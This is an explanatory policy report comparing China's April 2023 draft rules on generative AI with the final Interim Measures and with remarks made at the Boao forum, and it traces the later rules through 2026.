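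People who worked on large models were more likely to oppose a pause, with 45.71% against it, but 81.43% of them backed the framework. The write-up also gives 45.71% as the share of opponents who worked on large models, which can't be right because no whole number out of 173 opponents gives that percentage. The smallest group that fits both of the practitioners' figures is 70 people, of whom 32 would have opposed the pause and 57 would have backed the framework. Even in a random sample, a group of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

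The sample was probably far from random. The researchers don't explain how they recruited people, and 92% of respondents already knew about very large models, so the results can't be generalized to the Chinese public. Zeng, the lead author, had signed the letter, but the survey gave his position little support, since only a third of respondents wanted a pause. The result on the framework was more favorable to his field, and the question made it easy to agree because it gave no details of what the framework would contain or cost.

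## Did China's April 2023 draft rules match what was said at Boao?

The draft rules only partly matched what was said at Boao. The draft, which China's internet regulator published on 11 April 2023, backed domestic technology, as the executives at Boao had wanted, but its duties for companies were stricter than a vice minister's remarks there suggested. The final rules, in July, were closer to both the executives' wishes and the vice minister's remarks. No available evidence links the conference to either text.

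### What officials and academics said about regulation

Wang Jiangping, a vice minister at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), made the clearest official remarks on regulation. According to Gao, he said on the digital economy panel that China should be tolerant early in development, and that the government should step in and improve the laws when problems emerge. Xinhua quotes him as giving equal weight to development and regulation, and as wanting a stable, fair and predictable business environment.

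These versions are compatible but differ in emphasis. In Gao's, regulation mostly comes later, while in Xinhua's it accompanies development from the start. Neither specifies how serious a problem must be before the government acts. Wang was talking about the whole digital economy, so applying his remarks to chatbots is an inference, though a fair one, because the same panel discussed ChatGPT.

Zhu Xufeng, dean of Tsinghua University's public policy school, took part in the session "A Better Life Empowered by AI". Tsinghua's notice reports what he said at a youth roundtable about training young people for Chinese and global governance, but not what he said at the AI session. No other record of those remarks has been found, so the comparison on regulation relies mainly on Wang.

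### What the April draft required

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which has had the main authority over online content since 2014, wrote the draft. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, translated its 21 articles. Most of the duties fall on the "provider", an organisation or person that offers a generative AI service. The main ones were:

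- Generated content had to be "true and accurate", and providers had to take measures against false information (Article 4).
- The provider was responsible for the output as its producer, even when it only supplied the model to other companies through a programming interface (Article 5).
- Before launch, the provider had to submit a security assessment to the CAC and file details of its algorithms (Article 6).
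- Training data had to come from lawful sources and contain nothing that infringed intellectual property. The provider also had to ensure the data's "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" (Article 7).
- When output broke the rules, the provider had to filter it and, within three months, prevent a repeat through retraining or similar methods (Article 15).

The accuracy rule was the hardest to meet. In DigiChina's collection of expert comments, *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, Kimball Chen points out that language models learn patterns in text, not whether the text is true. A chatbot that answered a million questions a day and got 1% of them wrong would have broken the rule 10,000 times a day. Retraining is an unreliable remedy because it changes numbers that the model also uses for other answers, so fixing one mistake can cause another. The old mistake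 may also return when someone words the question differently.

Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, expected the data rule to make it hard for Chinese developers to assemble datasets as large as their foreign competitors'. She also doubted that Article 5 would work in practice. If a bank built a customer-service app on another company's model, for example, the model's developer would be responsible even for errors caused by the bank's own design.

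### Did the draft cover research?

In the translation by Huang and colleagues, Article 2 applies the rules to "the research, development, and use" of generative AI products, and to services for the public. On that reading, the rules would have covered a university laboratory that never released its model. Toner found this odd, since the remaining articles are about providers of products and services.

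Sun and Zeng, in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, call the translation misleading. They read the two parts as a single condition, so the rules apply only to those who both develop or use the technology and serve the public in mainland China. The Chinese grammar supports their reading, because a single particle (的) closes the whole condition. But once a company offered a public service, the draft also covered development, by regulating training data and the people who label it.

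The draft also didn't define "public." Sun and Zeng ask whether the term would cover a service licensed to one company for internal use, or an open-source model that anyone can download.

The final rules, the Interim Measures, settled most of the argument about research. They exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, though they still don't define "public".

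### How the draft compares with the remarks

Article 3 comes closest to what Du Lan of iFlytek had asked for. Under it, the state would support "indigenous innovation" in algorithms and frameworks, and encourage people to prioritize secure and reliable software, computing and data resources. But Du had asked the government to help develop a platform and take the lead on computing power, and the draft did not specify a project, budget or builder.

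The draft did less to address the concerns of Shen Dou of Baidu. He had complained that data did not flow freely between companies, and the draft did nothing to make them share it. Article 11 even restricted one kind of sharing, by barring providers from passing users' input to others unless another law allowed it. The draft also didn't cover what small businesses would do if they couldn't buy chips, which he had asked about.

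The strict duties are hard to reconcile with Wang's call for early tolerance. Baidu had opened Ernie Bot only to invited users by then, so the CAC was proposing to make providers responsible for every answer before most people in China had tried a domestic chatbot. A rule that no language model could fully meet would also have made the business environment less predictable, because companies would have had to guess which violations the CAC would punish.

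A regulator could still have accepted Wang's principle and decided that the problems had already emerged. Sun and Zeng connect the draft to data leaks and fraud, and to foreign cases, widely reported in Chinese media, of defamation by chatbots and of suicide after conversations with them. The draft was also closer to public opinion as suggested by Zeng Yi's survey, in which nine in ten respondents had supported a mandatory framework for large models.

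### One false answer under both texts

Suppose a student asks a chatbot when university applications close, and it gives a date a week too late. Under the April draft, the answer would have broken Article 4 just because it was false. The provider would have been responsible for the answer as its producer, and the student could have reported it to the authorities. The provider would then have had to filter the answer and, within three months, prevent the chatbot from repeating it. If the provider refused to correct the problem, or the circumstances were serious, the authorities could have suspended the service and fined the provider between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan.

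Under the Interim Measures, the wrong date is not automatically a violation. The provider must take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make output more accurate and reliable. A company that tests its chatbot and corrects known errors could argue that it has met this requirement. The company must still handle the student's complaint, and the student can still go to the authorities. But the duty to stop the output, retrain the model and report to the authorities now applies to illegal content, with no three-month limit.

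The result would be different if the chatbot had falsely told the student that a named professor was a convicted criminal. Both texts prohibit damage to a person's reputation, so the provider could be in breach no matter how carefully it had tested the model.

### What changed between April and July

 

The CAC released the final version, dated 10 July, on 13 July. The next day the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) published an article-by-article comparison of the two texts, which shows these main changes:

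| Subject | April draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Must be true and accurate | Effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Quality of training data | Provider must ensure it | Effective measures to improve it |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | All services for the public | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Retraining after a violation | Within three months | No deadline |
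| Fines set by the rules themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |
| Computing power and data | General support for secure resources | Shared computing power, platforms for public training data, wider access to public data |

Cooley's *China issues measures on generative artificial intelligence services* adds that the final version dropped a restriction on profiling users and a requirement to verify their identities. Some provisions became stricter. For example, providers now had to report illegal content to the authorities, and the CAC could have other bodies take technical measures against foreign services that broke the rules.

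The last row of the table is much closer to what Du and Shen had asked for. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) explains that sharing makes fuller use of chips, which are scarce under the American export controls, and that open datasets help with the shortage of Chinese text online. But Shen had complained about data held by companies, and opening up public data doesn't require them to share it.

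The wording of the final rules is also closer to Wang's. They give "equal importance to development and security", where he had paired development with regulation, and they provide for "tolerant and prudent" supervision (包容审慎). The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because such wording was already standard in official language. A State Council regulation on the business environment, in force since January 2020, used the same phrase for supervising new technologies.

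### Did Boao influence the rules?

The timing left little room for Wang's remarks to influence the draft. He spoke 13 days before the CAC published it, and the CAC belongs to a different part of the bureaucracy from his ministry. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) reports that regulators and their advisers quickly began working on a new text after ChatGPT appeared, because they considered the existing rules insufficient. He gives no starting date. If they began soon after ChatGPT's release, they had probably finished most of the work before the conference opened.

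The drafters could also copy a lot from earlier rules. The CAC had already led the writing of rules for recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see online, and for "deep synthesis", meaning AI-made or altered media. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) gives the dates for both.

| Rules | Draft | Final version | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 |
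| Deep synthesis | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 |
| Generative AI | 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 |

The algorithm rules created the registry where developers file information about their systems, and the April draft reused it. The deep synthesis rules already covered AI-generated text, but the CAC wrote them mainly with deepfakes in mind and finished them five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

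MIIT was one of the seven bodies that issued the Interim Measures, but this is weak evidence of Wang's influence, because MIIT had also signed the final versions of both earlier sets of rules after the CAC issued the drafts alone. Sheehan describes this as the CAC's usual method, which wins other agencies' support and makes enforcement easier. The CAC often uses experts from think tanks under MIIT when it writes drafts. Wang may therefore have known that rules were coming, in which case his remarks reflected a debate inside the government more than they shaped it.

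The public consultation, which closed on 10 May, is a more likely cause of the changes. Sun and Zeng report that industry representatives and lawyers questioned whether anyone could guarantee the authenticity of training data. Seven Chinese scholars proposed limiting security assessments to services that can sway or mobilise the public, and the final rules included this limit. The China Project also wrote that consultation with industry probably explains the softer language. No full list of the comments has been found, so it isn't known whether iFlytek or Baidu sent any.

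Companies like Baidu hardly needed a conference panel to make their views known to officials, because they could work with MIIT's experts. Baidu was one of more than 40 organisations that drafted industry standards for generative AI, which a research institute under the ministry introduced that spring.

### The rules in 2026

The Interim Measures have no expiry date, and the authorities have since added to them. In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document that sets numerical tests for the security assessment. For example, a provider must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The document treats inaccurate content as a risk mainly in sensitive uses such as medical information, which is much weaker than the April draft's requirement that all output be true.

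Labelling rules from the CAC, MIIT and two other bodies took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible or audible labels on AI-generated content that could mislead people, and hidden labels in the file's metadata. Platforms that distribute content must check for the hidden labels and warn users when they find them. The student would learn from a label that a machine wrote the answer, but not that the date was wrong.

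In June 2023 the State Council announced preparations for a general AI law. The legislature has since taken the smaller step of amending the Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026. A new article supports AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and calls for ethical standards, risk monitoring and security supervision. The amended law allows fines of up to 10 million yuan, according to the online reference Longterm Wiki. That is a hundred times the maximum in the April draft. The fines can apply to AI providers because the Interim Measures refer violations to the Cybersecurity Law and other existing laws for punishment.
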